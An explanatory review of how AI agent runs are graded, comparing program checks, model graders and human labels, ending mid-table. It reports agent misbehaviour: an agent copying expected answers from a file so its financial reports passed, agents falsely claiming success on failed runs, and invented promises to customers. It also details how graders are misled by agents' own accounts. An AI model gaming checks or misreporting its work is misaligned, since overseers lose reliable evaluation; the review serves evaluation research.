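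In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested that second kind of error at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They had coding models write 603 checking programs for office tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering. Every program gave full marks to the reference answer, which is the usual test of whether a check works. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make it useless to a client. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but it was one item in a weighted average, so the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

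Programs that people wrote more carefully might do better. Still, the experiment shows why a check needs to be tested on wrong answers as well as right ones. As with weighted rubrics, averaging also meant that a fatal error lowered the score only slightly.

The same team found checks that were too strict. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark, the agent must arrange a meeting by email and calendar. If the meeting's timing or format differs slightly from the expected result, the agent scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. A model grader can allow for such differences, but it may score the same work differently each time. The company's own model grader scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score.

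### Details that screenshots hide

Programs have a clear advantage over model graders when success depends on a small detail of the final state. *OpenComputer* (2026) provides 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with a program that inspects files and application data after the run. People labelled 120 runs, and the programs agreed with the human verdicts on 113, while a model grader agreed on 95. The grader used the agent's reasoning and actions to find the important steps, then inspected the screenshots for those steps and could request more.

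The model's errors often came from tiny differences on the screen. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, or format the wrong selection, but a program can read each cell's contents directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes runs that look correct in every frame but still fail. In one, the agent enters the right formula but closes the window before the file is saved. In another, it edits an image but never exports it to the required file.

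The comparison in *OpenComputer* somewhat favors the programs because they had already been repaired with a model's help. The model read trajectories and final states from a separate set of 450 simple tasks and compared its conclusions with the programs' verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and errors in the programs caused 76 of those disagreements. An automated procedure fixed 68 of these cases. On the 120 runs with human labels, the repairs raised agreement between programs and people from 85.2% to 94.1%. The model grader agreed with people on 79% of these runs, so most of the programs' lead came from repairs that depended on another model's reading of trajectories and final states.

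The benchmark also excludes 17 tasks that programs couldn't fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right boxes. The people, programs and model all worked from the same checklist of required results. The experiment therefore compares two ways of answering the first question, whether the result is right, but doesn't test whether either method can detect an unsound procedure.

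### Faults planted in correct runs

To test that, a researcher needs to know exactly what went wrong in each run, so Mohammadi planted the faults. In his simulated refund desk, a fixed script handles every case correctly to produce clean runs. A program then changes one step in a clean run and replays the edited run, so the tool results come from the simulation instead of being written by hand. The original run is the faulty run's *clean parent*.

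The test set contains 400 runs. One hundred are clean, and the other 300 contain 50 examples of each of six faults. In 175 of the faulty runs the fault is silent, and in the other 125 the outcome is wrong.

Two of the graders use Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The *reply-only grader* sees only the request and the agent's final reply, and decides whether the reply resolves the request. The *step-checking grader* sees the whole trajectory and checks each step against the procedure. A third grader is a program that applies eight fixed rules to the steps, for example that an eligibility check must pass before a refund. The table gives the number of runs that each grader flagged as faulty. Mohammadi did not run a final-state check, but the design implies that it would flag the 125 runs with a wrong outcome and no others.

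| Fault (50 runs each) | Final-state check | Eight rules | Reply-only grader | Step-checking grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0 | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 0 | 50 | 17 | 50 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 25 | 50 | 37 | 50 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 50 | 50 | 38 | 50 |
| Stops before finishing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
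| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0 | 0 | 25 | 9 |
| Clean runs flagged by mistake (of 100) | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |

A final-state check would catch every refund of the wrong amount. The reply-only grader differs because it relies on the reply, which in these runs states the authorised amount even though the agent paid a different one.

None of the first four faults in the table changes the reply, so the reply-only grader could not have detected them. It still flagged 38 of the 50 wrong refunds, a *recall* (the share of faulty runs that a grader flags) of 76%. Its recall across the four faults ranged from 34% to 76%.

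Mohammadi's measure of *paired discrimination* exposes the problem:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean parents flagged).

If a grader flags every faulty run and none of the parents, Δ is 1. If it flags both equally often, Δ is 0, even if its recall is high. For each of the first four faults, the reply-only grader received identical text for the faulty run and its parent, so it gave both the same verdict and Δ was 0.

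The grader's apparent recall on refunds of the wrong amount came from its tendency to reject certain ordinary replies. It flagged the clean reply in 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 cases where the order had already been refunded, but in none of the 50 other cases. The agent can refund the wrong amount only where it should issue a refund, so the runs with this fault all came from the kinds of cases in which the grader often flagged the clean reply too.

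Subtracting the overall rate of false alarms would not solve this. The grader flagged 76% of the wrong refunds and 33% of all clean runs, and that 43-point difference disappears only when each faulty run is compared with its own parent. Splitting the faults by outcome has the same problem. The reply-only grader flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% of the silent ones, but its paired discrimination was only 0.39 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. All of that discrimination came from the two faults that change the reply.

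The step-checking grader had a Δ of 1 on each of the first four faults. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when given the same instructions. Its recall was 99%, but it could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. Taking the majority verdict from three readings by the larger model tripled the cost without a measurable improvement.

### What the grader saw and what it was asked

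The reply-only grader saw less of the run than the step-checking grader and also received a different question. Mohammadi tested every combination of these two factors to separate their effects, and published his predictions before running the test. The table shows the paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
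|---|---|---|
| Saw only the request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Saw every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Telling the grader to check the steps made no difference when it could see only the reply. When it could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had issued without the check or for the wrong amount. However, it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests with an invented product code, and 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy. A grader that sees evidence of a minor fault may therefore still pass the run because it wasn't asked about that kind of fault.

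The new test also ran on a later version of the software that serves the model. The reply-only grader's recall on the four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although its instructions and the runs were the same. Its paired discrimination stayed at zero, which means that it could not do the task on either version. A developer who looked only at recall would have wrongly concluded that the grader had become much worse.

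### The invented promises

The last planted fault in the table leaves the procedure and the refund intact and adds one of four false sentences to the reply. The step-checking grader flagged the sentence about a voucher all eight times it appeared. It flagged the other three, which promise a replacement, a cancelled subscription or a courier, in one of 42 runs.

The grader passed one run in which the agent tells the customer that it has cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appears in the record. The grader went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92. Its instructions included the rule that a reply may assert only what the tool results support. In most of its 41 misses, the grader discussed the reply, and in 11 it mentioned the false sentence and accepted it.

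Having the steps gave the grader no measurable advantage on invented promises. Its paired discrimination was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the reply-only grader. The rule program missed all 50 invented promises because none of its rules checks the reply. A final-state check would also miss them, since a promise changes nothing in the database. But a false promise may matter more to the customer than a skipped lookup.

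### How far the results carry over

All these figures come from one simulated support desk and two small models. Paired discrimination would be zero for any grader that sees only an unchanged request and reply, because its inputs are identical. The other results could differ with stronger models or other tasks, and the finding about promises is based on only four sentences. The step-checking grader raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

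Planted faults are also more clear-cut than natural ones. Mohammadi let the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 cases itself. The rules and the outcome check flagged 13 of these runs, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking grader flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent an answer that sounded like a resolution. The sample is small and the same model acted as agent and grader, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives a reason to doubt that graders with near-perfect scores on planted faults would do as well in real use.

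### Combining the two

A program can check the path as well as the final state, so checks that go beyond the result don't all need a model. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 company policies for a simulated flight-booking service in *PROBE*. They checked 16 of these with programs that read the full record, including whether the agent used the right currency or booked a restricted destination. A model helped to check the other four during training, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed an action. After a study with human labels, they also re-scored all their results with programs alone.

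At the refund desk, a rule that an eligibility check must come before a refund is simple to program and would catch the silent fault every time. Rules that prescribe too much are risky. Mohammadi tried a ninth rule that required the script's exact order of steps. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice and flagged no clean run. But it flagged 27 of the 47 runs by the live agent that had passed the original eight rules, many because the agent had referred the case to a colleague more than once.

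A program and a model may also apply different standards under the same name. *AgentLTL* (2026) used both to judge whether an agent's answer rested on its tool results. The program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model only 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but two unrelated graders with those acceptance rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.09. The program's test was closer to a minimum requirement, while the model required support for every factual claim, so replacing one with the other changes what the score means.

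Once several checks have run, something has to combine their results. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, record the agent's actions, the logs of the services it used and the final state. Their score is

score = safety × (α · completion + β · robustness),

where completion measures how much of the task the agent finished, robustness measures recovery from simulated technical faults, and α and β are weights that add up to 1. Programs search the record for forbidden actions, and a single match sets safety, and therefore the whole score, to zero. A model grades only the open-ended parts, such as the quality of a text.

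An ordinary model grader missed 44% of the safety violations that this combined system found, and 13% of the failures to recover from a fault. Ye and colleagues used the combined system's findings as the standard, so the comparison doesn't count violations that only the model grader flagged.

To keep a good process from hiding a bad result, *WeaveBench* instead takes the lower of the process score and the score for the finished work, and it gives zero if the grader finds a forbidden shortcut. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI also recommend strict pass-or-fail conditions for essential facts, with a more detailed score for everything else. They want the trajectory inspected for cheating even when the output is perfect. In one of their tasks, an agent opened the file with the expected answers and copied them into its financial reports, which then passed.

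The refund desk results suggest using different checks for different faults. If a developer flagged every run that failed the final-state check, any of the eight rules or the step-checking grader, only 41 of the 300 planted faults would go undetected, all of them invented promises. The rules reliably check the order of steps and the amounts, and the grader catches the pointless lookup, which no rule covers. The final-state check adds nothing to the rules in this simulation, because the record of every tool call is accurate and complete. It becomes necessary when the record can be misleading, as with the spreadsheet that the agent never saved. To catch the invented promises, a developer would need to compare each claim in the reply with the tool results, a separate check that Mohammadi did not test.

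## How far do graders agree with careful human labels?

Mohammadi knew which refund runs were faulty because he had planted the faults. Natural runs don't come with correct labels, so researchers have people read and judge them, then measure how often a grader reaches the same verdict. That rate depends on the grader, how often the agent succeeds, and how well the people agree with each other.

### Why accuracy misleads

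*Accuracy* is the share of all runs that the grader judges correctly. Suppose an agent succeeds at 200 of 1,000 tasks, and a grader accepts 90% of the successful runs and 30% of the failed ones.

| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 180 | 240 | 420 |
| Grader rejects | 20 | 560 | 580 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The grader is right about 740 runs, an accuracy of 74%, but a grader that rejected every run would reach 80%. Only 180 of the 420 runs it accepts, or 43%, are real successes, so a developer who used the accepted runs as training examples would be training mostly on failures. Publishing the acceptance rate as the success rate would mean claiming 42% for an agent whose true rate is 20%.

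Other measures keep the two kinds of error apart:

- *precision* is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, here 43%;
- *recall* is the share of successful runs that the grader accepts, here 90% (Mohammadi's recall counted faulty runs flagged, but the studies below count successes accepted);
- the *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that the grader accepts, here 30%.

The correction for chance in Cohen's kappa works as follows:

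κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach with the same acceptance rates. In the example, c = 0.42 × 0.20 + 0.58 × 0.80 = 0.548, so κ = (0.74 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) = 0.42. The grader that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0, despite its higher accuracy.

Precision depends on the agent as much as on the grader. If the agent succeeds in a share s of its runs and the grader has recall r and false positive rate f, then

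precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·f).

The same grader's precision rises from 43% to 75% when the agent succeeds half the time. To reach 90% precision on the weaker agent without losing recall, the grader could mark at most 2.5% of failed trajectories as successes.

Ma and colleagues report a case of misleading accuracy in the model that grades their simulated users. The model agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 simulated users, but the annotator had passed 90 of them, so passing everyone would have produced 90% agreement. The model's kappa was only 0.14, because it passed 6 of the 10 users that the annotator had failed.

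### Tests on web, phone and desktop agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. An expert reviewed each run and answered questions about its success, side effects and repetition. No model grader exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each grader judged successful were failures according to the expert.

The agents in that test succeeded in only 27% of their runs, which makes high precision hard to reach. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) later tested 30 graders, combining six designs with five models, on 931 runs by four agents on Android phones, covering 68 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged 53% of the runs successful. The graders' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

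One of the six designs, taken from *AgentRewardBench*, reached 88.6% precision when run on Gemini 3 Flash. Much of the apparent improvement over 70% could come from the different mix of runs. The design's published scores imply that it accepted about 13% of failed runs. If its error rates stayed the same on a set with 27% successes, its precision would be about 72%. This conversion is rough because error rates may well differ between phones and websites.

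*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, tests graders on 272 desktop runs, of which 139 succeeded. The runs come from OSWorld, which has its own checking scripts, but the team had people label them. The annotators failed a run if it left harmful changes that someone would have to undo, even if the agent carried out the instruction. The set is more manageable than real use because it leaves out runs of 25 steps or more, and tasks that no agent or nearly every agent solved.

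The team's best method requires a unanimous vote from several combinations of models and prompts. In the version presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, its precision on *CUARewardBench* is 88.0% and its negative predictive value, the share of rejected runs that really failed, is 95.3%. Neither measure shows how many runs, if any, the vote leaves undecided. The set contains about as many successes as failures, and for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the same error rates would give a precision of about 64%.

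An average over a whole test can also hide weakness on difficult runs. The best grader on *OSReward* was 89.7% accurate overall but 69.7% accurate on the hard cases.

### Similar scores, opposite errors

In the main part of their study, Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 agent runs without seeing any model's verdict. The experts received the same instructions and database records as the graders, so differences in information could not explain any disagreements between them. The experts judged by majority vote that 44 runs succeeded and 56 failed.

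| Grader | Kappa | Failures accepted (of 56) | Successes rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | 0.74 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.68 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 2 | 18 |

Qwen has the highest kappa, but it accepted five times as many failed runs as Claude. Ma and colleagues chose Claude as their default grader because they preferred to underestimate agents. On these 100 runs, the success rate was 34% according to Claude, 44% according to the experts and 51% according to Qwen.

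The phone study shows a sharper contrast between two designs with similar accuracy, 80.1% for one running on Qwen2.5-VL and 78.1% for another running on GPT-5-mini. The first accepted 98% of successes and about 40% of failures, while the second accepted 64% of successes and about 6% of failures.

Wang, Gu and colleagues looked for errors that did not depend on the grader's design by finding runs on which at least four of five existing grader designs gave the wrong verdict. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and in 30 of them the graders had rejected a success. With Qwen there were 78, and in 71 of them the graders had accepted a failure. Only 22 runs appeared on both lists. Adding a grader that uses a different model may therefore correct mistakes that new instructions for the same model would not.

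Leniency matters less for ranking agents than for estimating their success rates. The researchers calculated success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, then compared each grader's ranking of them with the human ranking. Graders with a higher F1 produced more accurate rankings, with a correlation of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Precision alone had no relationship with ranking quality. The lenient Qwen grader's ranking was almost correct, with a correlation of 0.92, although its success rate estimates were off by 17 percentage points on average. A lenient grader can still rank agents well if it favors all agents about equally, but its success rates would mislead anyone deciding whether an agent is good enough to use.

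### The Universal Verifier against human labels

Rosset and colleagues tested their Universal Verifier on *CUAVerifierBench*, a collection of labelled web runs that they released in April 2026. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs, and annotators from an outside company, Browserbase, labelled the other 106. The table gives the results for outcome verdicts.

| Grader | Kappa, in-house | False positive rate | Recall | Kappa, Browserbase | False positive rate | Recall |
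|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 76% | 0.13 | 60% | 88% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 56% | 0.36 | 28% | 82% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 67% | 0.26 | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 43% | 0.31 | 26% | 71% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 68% | 0.58 | 8% | 69% |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failure, but it rejects almost a third of successes. At least some of the work on the system used the in-house runs as a development set, so the Browserbase figures are the fairer test. The false positive rate in those figures is 8%, which is low but higher than the "near zero" in the paper's summary.

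Giving the older graders a stronger model mostly made them stricter. They accepted fewer failures but also fewer successes, and WebJudge's kappa on the in-house runs fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their grader's advantage comes from its design, not the model. The best grader in the phone study was a plain request containing the agent's actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. This result need not contradict their conclusion, because 98.7% of the phone runs had no more than 48 screenshots. The grader usually received every screenshot, so a more elaborate method for selecting evidence couldn't have added much.

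The choice of grader can greatly change a published result. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the small agent Fara-7B has a success rate of 74.6% according to the benchmark's own grader but 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The first grader tends to accept failures and the second tends to reject successes, so the true rate is probably between the two.

### Labels that changed after people read the verdict

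The Browserbase annotators are the ones who revised some of their labels after reading the Universal Verifier's output. The kappa of 0.58 in the table uses the revised labels. With the original ones, agreement on outcomes was much lower, at 0.39. The published rates allow a reconstruction of the counts behind this change:

| | Human label: success | Human label: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading: Universal Verifier accepts | 11 | 4 |
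| Before reading: Universal Verifier rejects | 18 | 73 |
| After reading: Universal Verifier accepts | 11 | 4 |
| After reading: Universal Verifier rejects | 6 | 85 |

The Universal Verifier's verdicts are the same in both halves. Its recall rose from 38% to 65% only because the annotators relabelled a net 12 runs as failures, all of which it had rejected.

Reading the Universal Verifier's reasons may have helped people see failures they had missed. One annotator had given an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS pickup point because they sounded like normal UPS services. After reading the verifier's reasons and checking the screenshots again, the annotator found that none of them showed those services. Anyone can check an objection like this against the record, and if it is correct, the new label is better than the old one.

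The other reading is that annotators deferred to the model. Of the 34 outcome judgments they changed (16.6% of the total), 33 moved toward the Universal Verifier's verdict, and they had read a detailed argument for that verdict but none against it. They did not always defer, though. The human majority still disagreed with the Universal Verifier on 10 of the 106 runs, down from 22.

The study had no control group to separate the two explanations. Researchers could show some annotators equally detailed reasons for the opposite verdict, or give new annotators the decisive screenshots without any verdict. Annotators described specific mistakes, so correction is the more plausible explanation for many of the changes. Even so, 0.39 is the safer figure for the Universal Verifier's agreement with people, because it uses the labels annotators gave before reading the verifier's verdicts.

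Reading the same reasons hardly brought the annotators closer to each other. Their raw agreement on outcomes rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because both now labeled more runs as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to about 63%.

### Where people agree and where they don't

The same annotators agreed even less about the process, and judging the process is the main thing a holistic grader adds to a final-state check. Their kappa was between 0.40 and 0.45 when they judged whether the agent had worked well, and 0.36 when the researchers converted the annotators' detailed scores into pass or fail with a threshold of 0.8. The two annotators' scores for a run differed by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so many runs passed with one annotator and failed with the other.

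People agree much more on narrower questions. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia asked annotators which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The kappa between annotators and reviewers ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for the choice of subgoal. Both groups worked from detailed guidelines, and none of the questions required an overall judgment of the agent's work.

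The table compares human agreement on these questions with the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step serve? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did the agent complete the subgoal at any point in the run? | 95.6 | 94.1 |
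| What share of subgoals did the agent complete? | 96.0 | 93.0 |

The first four rows report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and "no" answers so that the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The fifth row is the share of correct answers, and the last is 100 minus the average error in percentage points.

The grader's final scores match the human scores much more closely than some of its judgments about individual steps do. This is partly because a subgoal counts if any one step completes it, so crediting the wrong step doesn't hurt the grader's results in the last two rows. Errors can also cancel out when the grader wrongly passes one subgoal and wrongly fails another.

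The clearest weakness is in judging feasibility. People marked subgoals as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting, so more reasoning widened the gap. A developer could trust this grader to estimate how much of a task the agent completed, but not to judge whether the agent or the environment was to blame for the rest.

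### What "human-level agreement" means

Rosset and colleagues say that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For process, this is true even of the labels annotators gave before reading the verifier's verdicts. Kappa was 0.43 between the verifier and the annotators, and 0.36 to 0.45 among the annotators. For outcomes, it is true only of the revised labels. Before the revision, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39 with their combined verdict.

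Matching human agreement is also a low standard when that agreement is only moderate. Two people whose ratings of process have a kappa of 0.4 are often applying different ideas of good work. A grader that reaches the same kappa may have learned one of those ideas or a third, and we can't tell which from the kappa.

The usual comparison also favours the grader, because it compares the rate at which two annotators agree with the rate at which the grader matches a group's labels. In the phone study, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs, while the best grader matched the final human labels on 90.9%. Either annotator in a pair can be wrong, so their agreement rate can be lower than the accuracy of each. If the annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, 88.4% agreement would mean that each was right about 94% of the time, more often than the grader. Real annotators share some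 misconceptions, so this figure is uncertain. A fairer test would hold out one annotator and compare both that person and the grader with the consensus of the others.

Human errors also average out more easily than model errors. A panel can outvote one careless annotator, but a lenient model grader asked the same question five times will mostly give the same lenient judgment.

### One benchmark's labels under another's rules

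Even when experts agree on a label, it depends on what they were told to count as success. Rosset and colleagues had one of their own experts use their outcome guidelines to review 30 *AgentRewardBench* runs that the original annotators had labelled successful and in which the agent had stopped within its step limit. The expert disputed 8 of the success labels. In one of the disputed runs, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen a screenshot from a phone.

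Rosset and colleagues' false positive rate of 27% is the share of labelled successes that one expert rejected. The term normally means the share of *failed* runs that a grader accepts. With only 30 runs, the share in the full set could plausibly be from 14% to 44%, and a second expert might have rejected different runs.

Lù and Kazemnejad's annotators agreed with each other on 89.3% of the runs used to measure their consistency. High agreement within a project shows that its annotators apply the rules in the same way, but people on another project may still reject the rules or the way the annotators applied them. Switching to the stricter guidelines would also change the graders' scores. Where a grader had accepted a disputed run, its correct verdict would become a false positive, and where it had rejected one, its apparent mistake would become a correct verdict. The precision limit of 70%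 could therefore rise or fall, and the review can't show which because it didn't include the runs that *AgentRewardBench* had labelled as failures.

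## What do graders actually weigh?

Agreement with human labels shows how often a grader reaches the right verdict, but not what the verdict depends on. A developer can look for that in the grader's instructions or in the reasons it gives, but only changing something in the record and seeing whether the verdict changes provides evidence of influence.

If deleting the refund desk agent's eligibility check from an otherwise identical record changes the verdict, the check affected the grader's judgment. An instruction to make sure the agent checked eligibility doesn't prove this, and neither does the grader's statement that the agent followed the whole procedure, because a grader can overlook an instruction and still write a plausible explanation.

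Instructions have some effect. Mohammadi's grader, for example, caught more faults when he told it to check every step than when he asked only about the reply. But an instruction may fail to remove an unwanted influence. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seeing an earlier score next to the item shifted the scores that model graders gave. Neither a warning nor a request to reason step by step reduced the shift in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried them.

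A grader's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) asked models to compare two texts, one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), and then swapped the labels. On one set of texts, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% in favour of whichever text had the newer date, and Gemini's by 4%. The models explained their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness. The study used written answers, not agent runs, but a grader's explanation of its verdict on a trajectory deserves the same caution.

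Some verdicts change when the same grader rereads the same record, so a test that alters the record shows an effect only if verdicts change more often than they do on rereading. If deleting a passage changes the verdict, the passage influenced the grader, but it may have been good evidence that the grader was right to rely on.

### The agent's text and the screenshots

Sun and colleagues ran tests of this kind on *OSReward*, their July 2026 collection of 1,019 runs, of which human graders labeled 440 successes and 579 failures. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families carried out the runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Twenty-seven general-purpose models then graded the runs under the same conditions. Each received the task, the agent's thoughts and actions from the whole run, the last five screenshots, and instructions warning that the action history might wrongly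 report success.

For twelve of the models, Sun and colleagues then changed one part of the input at a time. They also reran the graders on unchanged records, with some randomness in the output, and measured how often a grader contradicted its earlier judgment.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's thoughts and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
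| Send a different selection of screenshots | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
| Change nothing and run the grader again | Stable | 6–9% |

Removing all of the text flipped at least two and a half times as many verdicts as rerunning the grader, while choosing different screenshots had no more effect than chance. Without the text, accuracy fell several times more on web tasks, where the text records what the agent typed and the last few screenshots often don't.

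The flips also show how often the text misleads graders. Every flip creates an error or corrects one, so if 22.7% of verdicts flipped with a net loss of 7.2 points, about 15% became wrong and about 8% became right. When only the thoughts were missing, about 6.7% became wrong and 4.9% became right. Some of these flips are noise, but the agent's thoughts seem to have misled graders almost as often as they helped.

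When Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from 1 to 16, each grader's accuracy moved by two or three points without a trend. More screenshots therefore add little for a grader that has the full text. Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly that the screenshots barely matter, but every input they tested included at least one. An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual verdicts, which matter for training because each run's verdict is used separately.

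Removing the thoughts still leaves part of the agent's account of the run. In web tasks, for instance, the final answer is an action, so it stayed in the record.

### Why graders accept failed runs

Across all 27 graders, accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes three to one, partly because the collection contains more failures than successes. Allowing for that, a grader was still slightly more than twice as likely to accept a failed run as to reject a successful one. For the strongest graders, the ratio of errors was about two to one.

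The graders' most common error was accepting an incomplete task. This made up two-thirds of all mistakes in a classification that a model made and people checked. In one example, the task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appears in the terminal, but the agent's account reads as if the task were complete, and several graders accepted the work as complete.

Sun and colleagues state that accepting failed trajectories was every grader's most common error, accounting for at least 48% of its mistakes. Their own figures contradict this for GPT-5.2, which accepted about 45 failures but rejected about 119 successes. Most of these models lean towards leniency, but not all of them do.

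One proposed explanation for the leniency is that graders rely on text. A grader that trusts the agent's account will accept a failed run that ends with a claim of success. This is plausible, but the tests that removed the text don't establish it. Graders became less accurate without the text, so it helped them overall. A direct test would keep the actions and screenshots the same and change only the claim of success.

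Results on hard cases offer some indirect evidence that graders depend on text. Sun and colleagues selected 284 runs, mostly ones their annotators had disagreed on, and deliberately included more failures, so that 70% of the runs had failed. Every grader's accuracy dropped by 20 to 43 points, to an average of 52%. The best grader scored 69.7%, the same as a grader that rejected every run. Graders were worst at catching failures in which the agent had misread the screen, and better at catching planning errors, which are visible in the agent's thoughts and actions. Graders that depend on text would show this pattern, although misread screens may simply be harder to notice.

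A grader can also be lenient because it requires too little evidence before it accepts a run, which is easier to change. Before Sun and colleagues trained their smaller grader, it accepted 40% of failed runs and rejected 1% of successful ones. After training, it made each error about 14% of the time. On the hard cases, the share of failures it accepted fell from 86% to 42%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 2% to 34%. Training made the grader better at telling failed runs from successful ones, but much of the change on the hard cases came from making it stricter.

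Other remedies helped less. A majority vote of the three best graders beat the best single grader by only about one point, because the graders tend to make mistakes on the same runs. At least one grader in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but any pool with one grader that accepts every run and one that rejects every run would reach 100%. More reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest model in that comparison and 0.4 points for the strongest.

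In the phone study by Wang and colleagues, graders accepted failed runs when the final screen resembled the right one, when the agent had finished only part of the task, or when it had ignored a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". They rejected successful runs when the decisive evidence appeared on an earlier screen or when the agent's change was never visible. A grader that relies on the final screen can therefore be too lenient on some tasks and too strict on others.

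### Judging how well the agent worked

*OSReward* also tested whether graders could judge the quality of successful runs. Annotators had rated each success on efficiency and on *alignment*, meaning whether the agent kept to what the user wanted and avoided side effects. For example, an agent that archived an email by mistake and then restored it would lose half the alignment score.

The best grader, GPT-5.5, averaged 63.5% across the efficiency and alignment ratings, on a measure that counts each level of quality equally. A grader that gave every run the same rating would score 50%. The best result was 71.4% for efficiency but only 58.7% for alignment, because graders gave nearly every run the top alignment rating. Repeated steps are easy to see in a record, but to notice an unwanted side effect, a grader has to compare each action with what the user asked for.

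This weakness matters because a holistic grader is supposed to catch silent faults, which leave the final result intact. The same models that judged success with nearly 90% accuracy were not much better than chance at noticing when an agent had strayed from the user's intention along the way.

### Confident claims of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false successes more closely, mainly using 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight model families. The agent claimed success at the end of 36% of the 1,730 failed runs. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the device. Because only telecom had such a check, it is unclear whether the check explains the lower share.

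Five models graded 295 of the runs. Advani reports each model's AUROC, which here is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect grader 1. No model exceeded 0.65, even with instructions to verify specific criteria or with the benchmark's full task description.

Advani argues that confident wording misleads the graders. In three of the models, the average failure score was 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with confident claims than for runs in which the agent admitted failure. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from that of what the agent admitted. If an agent says it couldn't issue a refund, that is good evidence of failure, and the grader should use it.

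A better test is to remove the agent's words. Advani removed the closing message in one version and everything the agent had said in another, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results.

| Grader | Full record | No closing message | No agent text |
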